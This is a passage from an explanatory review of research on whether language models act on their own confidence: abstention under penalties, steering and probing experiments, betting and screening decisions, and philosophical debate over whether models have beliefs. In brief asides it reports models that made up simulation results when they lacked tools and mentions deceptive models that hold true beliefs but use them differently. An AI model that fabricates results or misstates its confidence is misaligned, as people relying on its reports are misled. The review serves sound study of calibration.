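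The contracts show that poor estimates can lead to bad outcomes even when a model's decisions agree with them. Because every contract had the same reward and penalty, we can't tell from them whether a model adjusts its decisions to the stakes. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty for a wrong answer and found that models often gave informative estimates of their uncertainty but kept answering when the penalties made it better to abstain.

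## Does confidence cause a model to answer or hold back?

A model can estimate its chance of being right without using the estimate. In research on human memory, Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens's "Metamemory: A Theoretical Framework and New Findings" (1990) distinguished monitoring, which is assessing one's own knowledge, from control, which is directing one's own learning or thinking. A student who judges that she hasn't yet learned a list of words is monitoring her memory. If she keeps studying because of that judgement, she is also controlling her learning. But she could also judge accurately that she hasn't learned the list and stop studying anyway.

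Calibration and discrimination measure monitoring. To show that monitoring guides control, an experimenter has to change a model's confidence and see whether its choices change too. A correlation between confidence and choices isn't enough, because both might depend on something else, such as how obscure the question is. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such an experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2026).

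### Confidence first, then the choice

The researchers gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. In the first phase, the models had to pick an answer. The researchers used log-probabilities to measure each model's confidence in its answer, then recalibrated that measure on other questions. Because the models could not yet abstain, a decision to abstain could not have influenced the measured confidence.

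In the second phase, GPT-4o saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. It abstained 56.6% of the time, and more often when its first-phase confidence was low. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence reduced the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. But confidence was still far from a complete explanation, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 is a perfect fit.

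Kumaran and colleagues estimated from the fitted curve that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%. By the exam formula, this is the right threshold if a wrong answer loses about 3.3 points (0.77/0.23) for every point a right answer earns. But the estimate depends on what else the regression includes. The published coefficients for confidence alone put the threshold at about 56% (2.746/4.871), which implies a penalty of only about 1.3 points.

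The prompt also warned, falsely, that some questions might have no correct option, and advised that it was "better to be safe than sorry". If GPT-4o took this to mean that one question in five had no correct option, a first-phase confidence of 77% would become a credence of about 62%, and the implied penalty would fall to 1.6. The 77% figure may therefore partly reflect how the model interpreted the warning, rather than how heavily it weighs wrong answers. Gemma 3 27B had an even point of about 38% with the same prompt.

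GPT-4o's confidence predicted whether it would answer, but its decisions to abstain were not very good. Its accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all the questions to 69.1% on the 434 it answered, of which it got 300 right. With a penalty of 3.3 for each wrong answer, it would score about −140, so it would have done better to abstain every time. If the penalty were below about 1.5, it would have done better to answer everything, as in the first phase. Its choices beat both policies only for penalties between about 1.5 and 2.2.

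### Changing the confidence from inside

The third phase used activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. This requires access to the activations, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. For the first 25, its confidence in its answer was much higher than its confidence in the abstention option, and for the second 25, the two were close. The researchers subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's to get a "high-confidence" vector, and reversed it to get a "low-confidence" vector.

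Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 new questions. The strongest low-confidence steering raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest high-confidence steering lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% with the low-confidence steering to 53.7% with the high-confidence steering, as one would expect if Gemma had less reason to give the extra answers.

Steering might work by changing the model's confidence, or by changing how low its confidence must be before it abstains. The researchers tried to separate the two explanations with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the answers, and 26.2% to a change in the rule linking confidence to abstention.

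The 67.1% is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option was more probable than every answer. The intermediate variable was the change in the gap between these probabilities, which is almost the same thing as the choice itself. The steering vector has a similar problem. The researchers built it from a margin that includes the abstention option, so it may encode a tendency to pick that option (option 5) as well as confidence in the answer.

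The experiment shows that something inside Gemma that correlates with confidence also affects whether it abstains. The vector may represent confidence in the answer, because the two groups of questions differed more in Gemma's confidence in its answer (0.64 against 0.29) than in its confidence in abstaining (0.12 against 0.27). A stronger test would use a vector taken from a task with no abstention option.

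### Following a stated threshold

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its first-phase confidence and the threshold had effects of about the same size. But a one-point rise in confidence offset a 1.8-point rise in the threshold. If GPT-4o had simply compared the two numbers, as instructed, that figure would have been 1. DeepSeek's was 1.05.

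GPT-4o also abstained far too often. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but at a threshold of about 46% it was already as likely to abstain as to answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. A model choosing among four options can't have less than 25% confidence in its favourite option, so at 10% it should never have abstained. One possible reason is that the prompt described abstaining as asking an "oracle LLM" for advice, which sounds better than giving an uncertain answer.

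With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. This criterion selected for abstention, but not for a link between abstention and confidence. They also excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The result therefore applies to models that abstain reasonably often, with prompts that get them to do so.

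### Stated penalties

Models are better at following a stated confidence threshold for abstaining than at working one out from the penalty for a wrong answer. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions, telling them the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. In one condition, right answers and refusals both scored zero and wrong answers lost a point. The models could gain nothing by answering, yet they refused only 6% to 42% of the time on graduate-level science questions.

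Poor calibration can't explain this, because refusing is at least as good as answering however confident the model is. The models could also do the reasoning in a simpler setting. They refused 93% to 99% of the time when the science question was replaced with a blind choice among four boxes or doors, with the same scoring. They seem to have had a sound decision rule but not applied it when they also had a question to answer.

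Wu and colleagues then had a model answer the question, estimate its confidence and decide whether to submit the answer in separate calls. With a penalty of 8 points, this raised the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the same steps in a single prompt barely helped. Even with separate calls, the models scored well below the zero they would have scored by refusing everything.

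Some of the errors went the other way. In one reply, a model put its confidence at 0.95 when the penalty for a wrong answer was 8 points, so the expected score for answering was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points. But it reasoned that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain, because it compared the sizes of the reward and the penalty without weighting them by their probabilities.

Moon ran a newer test with 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of post-training. The prompt stated a threshold and gave an abstention a matching score, so that at a threshold of 75% an abstention was worth three-quarters of a right answer. Half the prompts also included a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". These were the average abstention rates on 500 factual questions:

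| Prompt | No scoring rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than a percentage point with the line, and slightly reduced it without the line. The models were mostly responding to the wording, so the 91% alone doesn't show that they were being careful about a strict threshold.

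Abstention had little room to rise above 93%, and much of it may have been sensible. One model, OLMo 3, abstained on 483 of the 500 questions, and when forced to answer these it got only 32% right. But Moon found the same insensitivity in four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions. Raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points. Without the extra line, the models also declined some questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the worst model. No fixed credence could justify it, although a stated threshold might conceivably change a model's credence.

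In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where ignoring the threshold scores 0 and following it exactly scores 1, they averaged 0.04. When the prompt gave the same numbers without any question, the average was 0.18. As in the box experiment, having a question to answer seems to make models follow the threshold less. Two slightly larger models scored 0.46 and 0.31 with a stated probability, but were almost as insensitive to the threshold as the rest when deciding about their own answers.

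These models had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones seem to respond more. Moon reports that the four frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models with penalties of up to 100 points, and Moon describes the effect on abstention as partial.

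A weak response to penalties can be rational. Moon's *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option from each question and set the penalty at 0.5, 1 or 2 points, with a reward of 4 for a right answer. Moon reports that an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. But these penalties only raise the confidence needed to justify answering from 11% to 33%. A model that doesn't notice that the correct option is missing, and is more than a third confident in its answer, is right to answer at all three penalties.

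### Confidence that it is right, or readiness to stand by it?

In all four models in the *Nature Machine Intelligence* study, verbal confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers less well than log-probability confidence did, but it helped to predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for log-probability confidence. Kumaran investigated this pattern in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a June 2026 preprint. A model answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing that another decision would follow. A later prompt showed the model its answer and asked whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

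Kumaran measured how well confidence predicted the later decision and how well it predicted correctness, both as an AUROC, and called the difference the decision-truth gap:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

The gap for verbal confidence averaged 0.16 across eight models, several question sets and different prompts, and it was about as large in models that reason before answering. So a model's verbal confidence predicts whether it will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. In the non-reasoning models, the gap for log-probability confidence averaged 0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero.

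A calibrated model that always makes the best choice can still have a positive gap, as the selective model in our exam does. It answers only when its confidence is high, so its confidence predicts its own decisions with an AUROC of 1. The same confidence predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.80, which leaves a gap of 0.20. Any agent that follows its confidence closely will have a gap like this, unless its confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

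Kumaran recognises this problem and compares two accounts of the gap. On the first, verbal confidence is a noisy reading of the evidence that the answer is right, and the model abstains when the reading is too low. On the second, verbal confidence also reflects a readiness to commit to the answer that is unrelated to correctness. Kumaran treated log-probability confidence as a measure of the evidence and removed the part of verbal confidence that it could predict. On the first account, the remainder would be noise and should predict nothing. Across eight combinations of model and question set, the remainder predicted whether the model answered or abstained with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. Kumaran concludes that the second account is correct.

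This conclusion doesn't follow if the same noise affects the decision. On the first account, the model abstains when the noisy reading is low, so noise that raises the reading makes the model more likely to stand by its answer without making the answer more likely to be right. The remainder should then predict the decision but not correctness, as it did. Kumaran emphasises the cases where a higher remainder went with *less* accurate answers, since noise alone wouldn't produce that. But an error shared by both measures of confidence, such as overrating options that sound familiar, could.

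People behave similarly when they are mistaken. Someone who is wrongly sure of the way will say she is sure and set off without asking, so her stated confidence predicts what she does better than it predicts whether she arrives. Kumaran accepts that verbal confidence can be a genuine confidence signal even if it is inaccurate. On that reading, the models' choices follow their credences, and the main fault is that these credences discriminate poorly between right and wrong answers.

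These results are more favourable than those of the betting experiments, but the tasks are very different. Deciding whether to stand by an answer is almost the same as rating one's confidence in it, while a bet requires the model to compare a probability with a price and choose a stake. A model could easily decide well when to stand by its answers and still bet badly.

The activations of Gemma 4 31B support the idea that the rating and the decision have a common source. A probe applied immediately after the model answered, before it saw the prompt about abstaining, predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of this information appears only once there is an answer to assess.

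Kumaran also built a steering vector from these early activations by comparing answers with high and low verbal confidence, then removed the part it shared with log-probability confidence. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already abstained on only about 15% of questions. The activations came from a task with no abstention option, so this vector avoids the main weakness of the earlier one. The result is therefore better evidence that an internal state behind a model's stated confidence helps to cause its choice, though so far it comes from one model.

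### When the choice moves and the estimate doesn't

If stated confidence and choices have a common source, they should usually change together. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, August 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a case where they did not. Twelve frontier models advised a client on whether an asset's price would be higher ten trading days later. They could give a probability, search the web or decline on the grounds that the outcome was unpredictable. The direction of a price over so short a period is close to a coin toss, so Aggarwal counts declining as correct and giving any probability as "commitment".

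The models committed 6.5% of the time when given only the question, 14.8% when the prompt added two past prices, and 54.0% with a professional-looking panel of market indicators. The average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose by only 3 percentage points, from 4.7 to 7.7, while the rate of commitment rose by 48.

However, most of these commitments were very weak. If we count only probabilities at least 15 points from 50%, the rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. A client who hears that the chance of a rise is 52% learns little more than they would from a refusal. The prompt also set no penalty for a poor forecast, and it described answering as giving the "best directional probabilistic call". We can't say that a model with a credence of 0.52 acts against it by reporting 52%. The experiment shows that the panel changed how models responded, but not that the new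 responses were worse by the models' own estimates.

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. The models gave higher probabilities to the rises that didn't happen than to those that did. But there were only 40 cases, and the models agreed with one another 90% of the time, so a few market reversals could have produced this result.

Aggarwal also tested whether the information in the panel mattered. In an experiment with 24 market events, the models committed 24.5% of the time with a short panel and 37.6% with a full one. With a full panel in which everything except the asset's name was false, the rate was 36.8%. The models had no way to detect the false figures, so they can't fairly be blamed for treating them like real ones, but the result shows that they weren't responding to anything predictive in the data.

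The average hides large differences between models. Three Claude models produced nearly all of the effect in this experiment. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, committed on 4.2% of the short panels and 62.5% of the full ones. Four models never committed, although the software couldn't read most of the replies from one of them. Three others committed nearly every time. These patterns weren't stable. Claude Haiku 4.5 committed on 45.8% of the full panels here, but never on a separate set of questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather.

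When Aggarwal asked the models to classify each question before acting, they labelled the unpredictable ones correctly 90% of the time with the full panel. They then committed in only 0.4% of the cases they had labelled unpredictable, with and without the panel combined. With the full panel, the instruction to classify reduced commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6%. On questions that the panel did answer, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value, the models almost always answered and were almost always right. Aggarwal concludes that the models could already judge which questions were unpredictable but didn't use that judgement, and trained a small model to do so. But the results would be the same if the models formed the judgement only when the prompt asked for it.

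## Do language models have beliefs for their actions to follow?

If Aggarwal's models judged a question unpredictable only when the prompt told them to classify it, they had no judgement to act against when they just gave a forecast. The same doubt applies to the bets, searches and exams, because a number that a model writes on request may not be a belief, and without a belief there is no gap between belief and action.

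Interpretationism leaves little room for a lasting gap between belief and action. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). They hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them (quoted in Smolin and Wilder, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, 2026). Suppose a model's stated probability is 70%, but it bets as if the figure were 40%. On this view, if 40% also fits its other choices, the model believes 40% and misreported its belief. If no figure fits, it has no belief on the matter, so its bets don't contradict one.

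Murray Shanahan argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a "bare-bones" model doesn't really know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this argument confuses a system's goal with its way of achieving it. Evolution favoured humans who passed on their genes, and people still keep track of what is true, at least some of the time. A model might likewise keep track of facts because doing so helps it predict text. This reply removes one reason for denying that models have beliefs, but it doesn't show that they have any.

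A sceptic can also reject the interpretationist definition. We can predict a thermostat well by assuming that it wants the room at 20 degrees and can tell when it is colder, but few people would say that it believes anything. Smolin and Wilder concede that someone could accept all their results and still deny that those results are evidence of belief.

### Paying for an honest answer

Economists have a standard way to find out what a person believes. They ask for a probability x that some claim is true, then pay $1 − (1 − x)² if it is true and $1 − x² if it is false. For someone with a credence of p, the expected payment is

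1 − p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x²

The derivative of the average payment with respect to the reported probability x is 2(p − x), so the average payment is highest when x equals the credence p. With a credence of 0.7, saying 0.7 earns 79 cents on average and saying 1 earns 70 cents. People who want the money therefore do best to report what they believe.

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this doesn't work with a language model, which can't receive the payment and might not care about it. The $100 in Pal and colleagues' betting experiment was imaginary. The prompt told the models to maximise a utility function but gave them no incentive to do so, and a model that bets badly may be following the instruction badly rather than ignoring a belief. Developers could use the payment formula as a reward in training, but the training might change what the model believes.

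Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models did too little for anyone to infer beliefs from their behaviour. That is less persuasive now than it was in 2024, because agents now carry out long tasks with tools. But researchers can still read and alter every activation in a model and run the same conversation again, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for beliefs inside the model.

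### Four standards for an internal belief

They set four standards for a representation that deserves to be called a belief. All four come in degrees.

**Accuracy.** On questions the model should be able to answer, the representation should mostly match the truth, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. But accuracy alone is weak evidence of belief. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true sentences from false ones, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

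The representation should be **coherent**. It should obey the rules of logic or probability, cover compound sentences and stay the same for different wordings of the same sentence. Researchers can test this even where nobody knows the truth. For example, the probabilities that the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd and that it is even should add up to one, though nobody knows which it is. But many things besides belief are coherent, including a representation of what is true in some imaginary world.

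**Uniformity** requires the same representation to work for cities, numbers and job applicants, so that researchers can use it to read beliefs on subjects they have not tested. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence against this in work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the pattern distinguishing true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

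**Use.** The model should rely on the representation when choosing its output. To test this, one could alter the activations behind "umbrellas help keep people dry" to resemble those of a false sentence, then ask the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using the representation. Such tests are generally hard to interpret, because a deceptive model also needs true beliefs but will use them differently.

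The steering experiments on Gemma are evidence of use, since changing an internal state associated with confidence changed how often the model abstained. They covered only one kind of choice and do not show how well that state meets the other three standards. The use standard also limits how large a gap between belief and action can be, because a representation that never affected what a model did would fail it, however accurate the representation was.

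### Is talk of confidence literal?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, conclude that when researchers say a model is 80% confident, they generally mean it literally, and ascribe to the model the same kind of mental state that helps to cause people's behaviour. They reject the reading that the model only gives a certain token a probability of 80%, because researchers also ascribe confidence in claims about the world, such as who directed a film. Researchers also seem to mean more than that they can get a useful, calibrated number out of the model, whatever lies behind it. Many say they want models to be honest about their uncertainty, and some have warned that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person, which is a warning that makes sense only if the model could have a confidence of its own.

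Claims about how confident a language model is, taken literally, could all be false, because models may have no credences, or degrees of confidence. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have them, but consider the evidence inconclusive. A model that can navigate a simulated environment using typed commands may have credences about the layout, or it may be exploiting statistical patterns in language. Probes can predict better than chance whether a sentence is true, but they could also do so if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true sentences.

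Even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them. The results of repeated sampling depend on the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of tokens more or less predictable. Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time at a temperature of 1. It would answer "yes" 94% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 67% at a temperature of 2, although nothing it has learned has changed. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all the tokens. This removes the distortion, but they still see no positive reason to think the share of "yes" answers equals the model's credence.

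The usual formula for calculating a model's confidence from token probabilities uses only the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If a model gives 50% to "yes", 10% to "no" and 40% to "probably", the formula gives 50/60, or 83%. "Probably" also expresses an opinion on the question, but nobody knows how to combine it with the other two. Rewording the question from "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" to "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can also change the result.

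Keeling and Street object to verbal confidence because chance affects which number the model writes. This shows that a single reply can't be identical to a credence, but a measurement with some random error can still be informative, like the reading from a bathroom scale that is sometimes a kilogram out. An experiment can test whether a model's replies are measurements of anything by checking whether different replies point to the same underlying value.

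### Do models' probabilities obey the rules?

One such check uses the laws of probability. For any two events, P(A) + P(B) must equal P(A and B) + P(A or B). If a model gives 0.5 to rain, 0.4 to wind, 0.3 to both and 0.8 to at least one, the two sides come to 0.9 and 1.1. Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths used such identities in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) and found that models broke them in ways that resembled human errors.

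*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether seven newer models follow the law of total probability. If the chance of a storm is 50%, and the chance of a flood is 60% with a storm and 10% without one, the overall chance of a flood must be 35%. Some discrepancies arise only because rewording a question changes a model's answer, so the study separates this noise from persistent incoherence. Two models were coherent to within about 2 percentage points on average, but three were persistently incoherent. In every model, large discrepancies tended to accompany inaccurate answers. Models that reasoned at greater length were no more coherent.

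Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of real events. They checked whether a model gave equivalent events the same probability, whether probabilities that should add up to 1 did so, and whether any event got a higher probability than a broader event that includes it. When they asked for each probability in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and check had violations in more than half the scenarios. When they asked for the probabilities in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

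Giving an event a probability of 0.61 in one conversation and 0.62 in another is enough for a Dutch book, so the first result may partly reflect random variation. The second result doesn't show that the models had coherent credences all along, because a model that has just given France a 30% chance of winning the World Cup can use that figure to make the next ones fit. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no set of probabilities that carries over between conversations. This matters for the experiments on action, because Pal and colleagues asked for the confidence and the bet in separate conversations, while Barkan and colleagues got the estimate and the decision in a single reply.

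Incoherence doesn't rule out belief. People's probabilities are incoherent too, and we still explain their actions by their beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin et al., 2026) points out that someone can truthfully report the beliefs they act on even if those beliefs don't form a valid probability distribution.

### Updating on evidence

By Bayes' rule, evidence that is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false should multiply the odds on the claim by four, for example from 1:1 (50%) to 4:1 (80%). *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares the changes in models' log-odds with the changes that Bayes' rule predicts from the models' own likelihoods, and finds that larger and more capable base models are more consistent. It measures consistency by correlation, which can be high even when the changes are the wrong size. A model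 that always changed its log-odds by half the correct amount would go from 50% to only 67% in the example, but could still have a perfect correlation.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model updated its beliefs badly or started with poor ones. In an experiment with biased coins, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) finds that models broadly follow Bayes' rule and that their errors come mainly from poor initial probabilities.

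Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account. They measured how far each result was from a Bayesian update, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, and others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the tasks the probabilities were meant for.

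This is possible because Bayes' rule can give a wrong answer when the likelihoods put into it are wrong. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 50%, and a model estimates that a test is positive for 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones. After a positive test, Bayes' rule gives 90%. If the true rates are 70% and 30%, the correct answer is 70%, which is where a model arrives if it moves only halfway from 50% to 90%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong. A model that departs from its stated likelihoods may therefore be sensibly using something that those likelihoods leave out.

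Filbry and colleagues removed this complication by inventing eight classes of protein and telling the models exactly how likely each measurement was for each class. The models chose experiments, saw the results and gave a probability for every class. Without reasoning, the probability they eventually gave the right class was, on average, over 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian calculator choosing its own experiments. With reasoning, newer models were almost exact, and Gemma 4 31B matched the calculator. In a harder version that required a simulation, models without tools sometimes made up the simulation's results, but Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the calculator once it could run code. These results show that recent models can calculate with probabilities they are given, but not that they have credences of their own.

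### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested the question more directly. If a model has a credence about something, that one number should help predict many different answers and choices. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judged from a patient's profile whether they had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

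For each case, the researchers sent 16 separate prompts, all of which told the model to reason before answering. One asked for a probability, one for a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for the range that contained the probability. Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 presented four decisions in three ways each:

| Stated threshold for acting | The same decision as a bet | The same decision as costs of errors |
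|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | Win 2 points or lose 1 | Missing a case is 2 times as bad as a false alarm |
| 20% | Win 4 points or lose 1 | 4 times as bad |
| 10% | Win 9 points or lose 1 | 9 times as bad |
| 5% | Win 19 points or lose 1 | 19 times as bad |

The versions in each row are equivalent for anyone who maximises expected points, because by the exam formula a bet that wins r points or loses one is worth taking when the chance of winning is above 1/(r + 1).

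The researchers assumed that each case has a latent belief z, an unobserved number between 0 and 1, and that the 16 answers depend on each other only through z. The stated probability varies randomly around z. For a yes-or-no decision, the equation is

logit P(act) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(x) = log(x/(1 − x))

Here β is positive, so a higher latent belief always makes the model more likely to act. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −α/β, which gives its decision threshold t. We can then rewrite the equation as

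odds of acting = (odds of z ÷ odds of t)^β

Suppose the latent belief is 30% and the threshold is 20%. The corresponding odds are 3/7 and 1/4, and their ratio is 1.71. With a β of 1, the model acts 63% of the time. With a β of 5, it acts 94% of the time, which is closer to the sharp cut-off of an ideal decision-maker.

After fitting these equations on one set of cases, the researchers inferred z for new cases from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also predicted the probability answers from the decisions in the same way. For the most capable models, the predictions put a pair of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two latent numbers instead of one, or more flexible curves, didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

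These figures alone don't show that a model follows its instructions, because each prompt has its own α and β. If a model screened patients only above 70% when the prompt set the threshold at 33%, its fitted threshold would be 70% and its decisions would still be easy to predict. The researchers therefore built the stated threshold into the equation, fitted it on two of the three ways of presenting a decision, and predicted the third. The strongest models remained highly predictable, even when the domain was also new, but the weaker ones became much less predictable. Among the three models plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra had the fitted thresholds closest to the stated ones. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision in another form.

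For the best models, the single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This partly answers Keeling and Street's doubts about verbal confidence, since the stated probability is a good guide to something that also predicts the model's choices. It is less certain that this something is a credence, because a fixed impression of how ill a patient looks would also make the 16 answers agree. An interpretationist could accept that such an impression is a credence if it affects decisions the way a credence should. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use would require evidence about the internal state that produces the answers, which a study of outputs can't provide.

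### Whose belief is it?

A model that reasons before it answers may reach different conclusions on different occasions. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then sampled five probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning also predicted one another better, sometimes much better, than answers that followed different reasoning.

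This could affect a test of consistency. Suppose a model's probabilities for one case have a standard deviation of 10 points, and half of the variance comes from the reasoning. The difference between two probabilities will then have a standard deviation of about 14 points if they come from separate conversations, and 10 if they share their reasoning. This may explain some of the mismatches in Pal and colleagues' experiments.

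### Why other experiments found larger gaps

Smolin and Wilder tested none of the models that often bet against their measured confidence in Pal and colleagues' experiment. The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, because Smolin and Wilder's weaker models also treated bets differently from equivalent decisions, and those models' stated probabilities were poorer measures of their latent beliefs. So Pal and colleagues' finding that confidence scores predict bets poorly still holds for models like those they tested, but some of the mismatch probably arises because the scores measure belief poorly.

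The studies also measure different things. Suppose a model is told to screen any patient whose probability is above a third. It gives four patients probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and screens only the last. A measure of ranking gives it a perfect score, because the patient it screens has the highest probability, but two of its four decisions contradict its instructions. A model can have a single belief that shapes all its choices and still get many of them wrong. The fitted thresholds suggest that this happens much less in the strongest models.

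Those models may also have overcome the habit of backing the more likely outcome, a habit that could explain some of the bad bets. At a credence of 30%, a model with that habit would decline the bet in the 20% row of the table, while a model with thresholds close to the stated ones would accept it. But Smolin and Wilder's task was easier in other ways, because it required only a yes or no, while Pal and colleagues' models had to choose a side and a stake.

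We need a different explanation for models that keep answering when the penalty for an error is high. In those tests, a model has to judge its own answer and perhaps withhold it. In Smolin and Wilder's study, the credence is about a patient, a player or an experiment, and the model only has to make a decision. Wu and colleagues' models followed the scoring rule when choosing among boxes but not when they had to answer a science question. A model could therefore use its credences well when deciding about a patient but badly when deciding whether to give its own answer. Smolin and Wilder's results are good evidence that the strongest models have usable credences about the world, but their study didn't test whether those models act on their credences about their own answers.

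They also don't show what happens over a longer interaction, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. Even in the Werewolf task, the models judged transcripts rather than playing. *From Drift to Coherence* finds that when a model answers the same question repeatedly, its probabilities drift at first, although it has learned nothing new. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) considers a game of twenty questions in which the model secretly chooses an object and answers yes or no. The model's internal probabilities could shift to another object without the other player noticing, because all its answers would remain consistent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) traces poor play in games against an opponent to broken links between observations, beliefs and actions. A model might therefore make good one-off decisions and still fail to carry a belief from one move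 to the next.

Finally, a mismatch with the stated threshold isn't always a mistake. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether it is irrational to require better odds for a bet than for an equivalent medical decision, since a risk-averse model might do so. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid this ambiguity by specifying the utility function and using tasks with known correct probabilities. But a model given one utility function in a prompt may still choose according to another.

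## Is the mismatch irrationality, or different preferences?

A doctor puts the chance that a patient has a certain disease at 10% and orders a scan. If missing the disease is four times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the threshold for scanning is 20%, as in Smolin and Wilder's screening decisions, and ordering the scan is a mistake. But she may think missing it is twenty times as bad, which puts the threshold just under 5% and makes her choice right by her own standards. She may also be surer of the disease than she admits, or have made an error in the calculation. We can't tell from one choice which explanation is correct.

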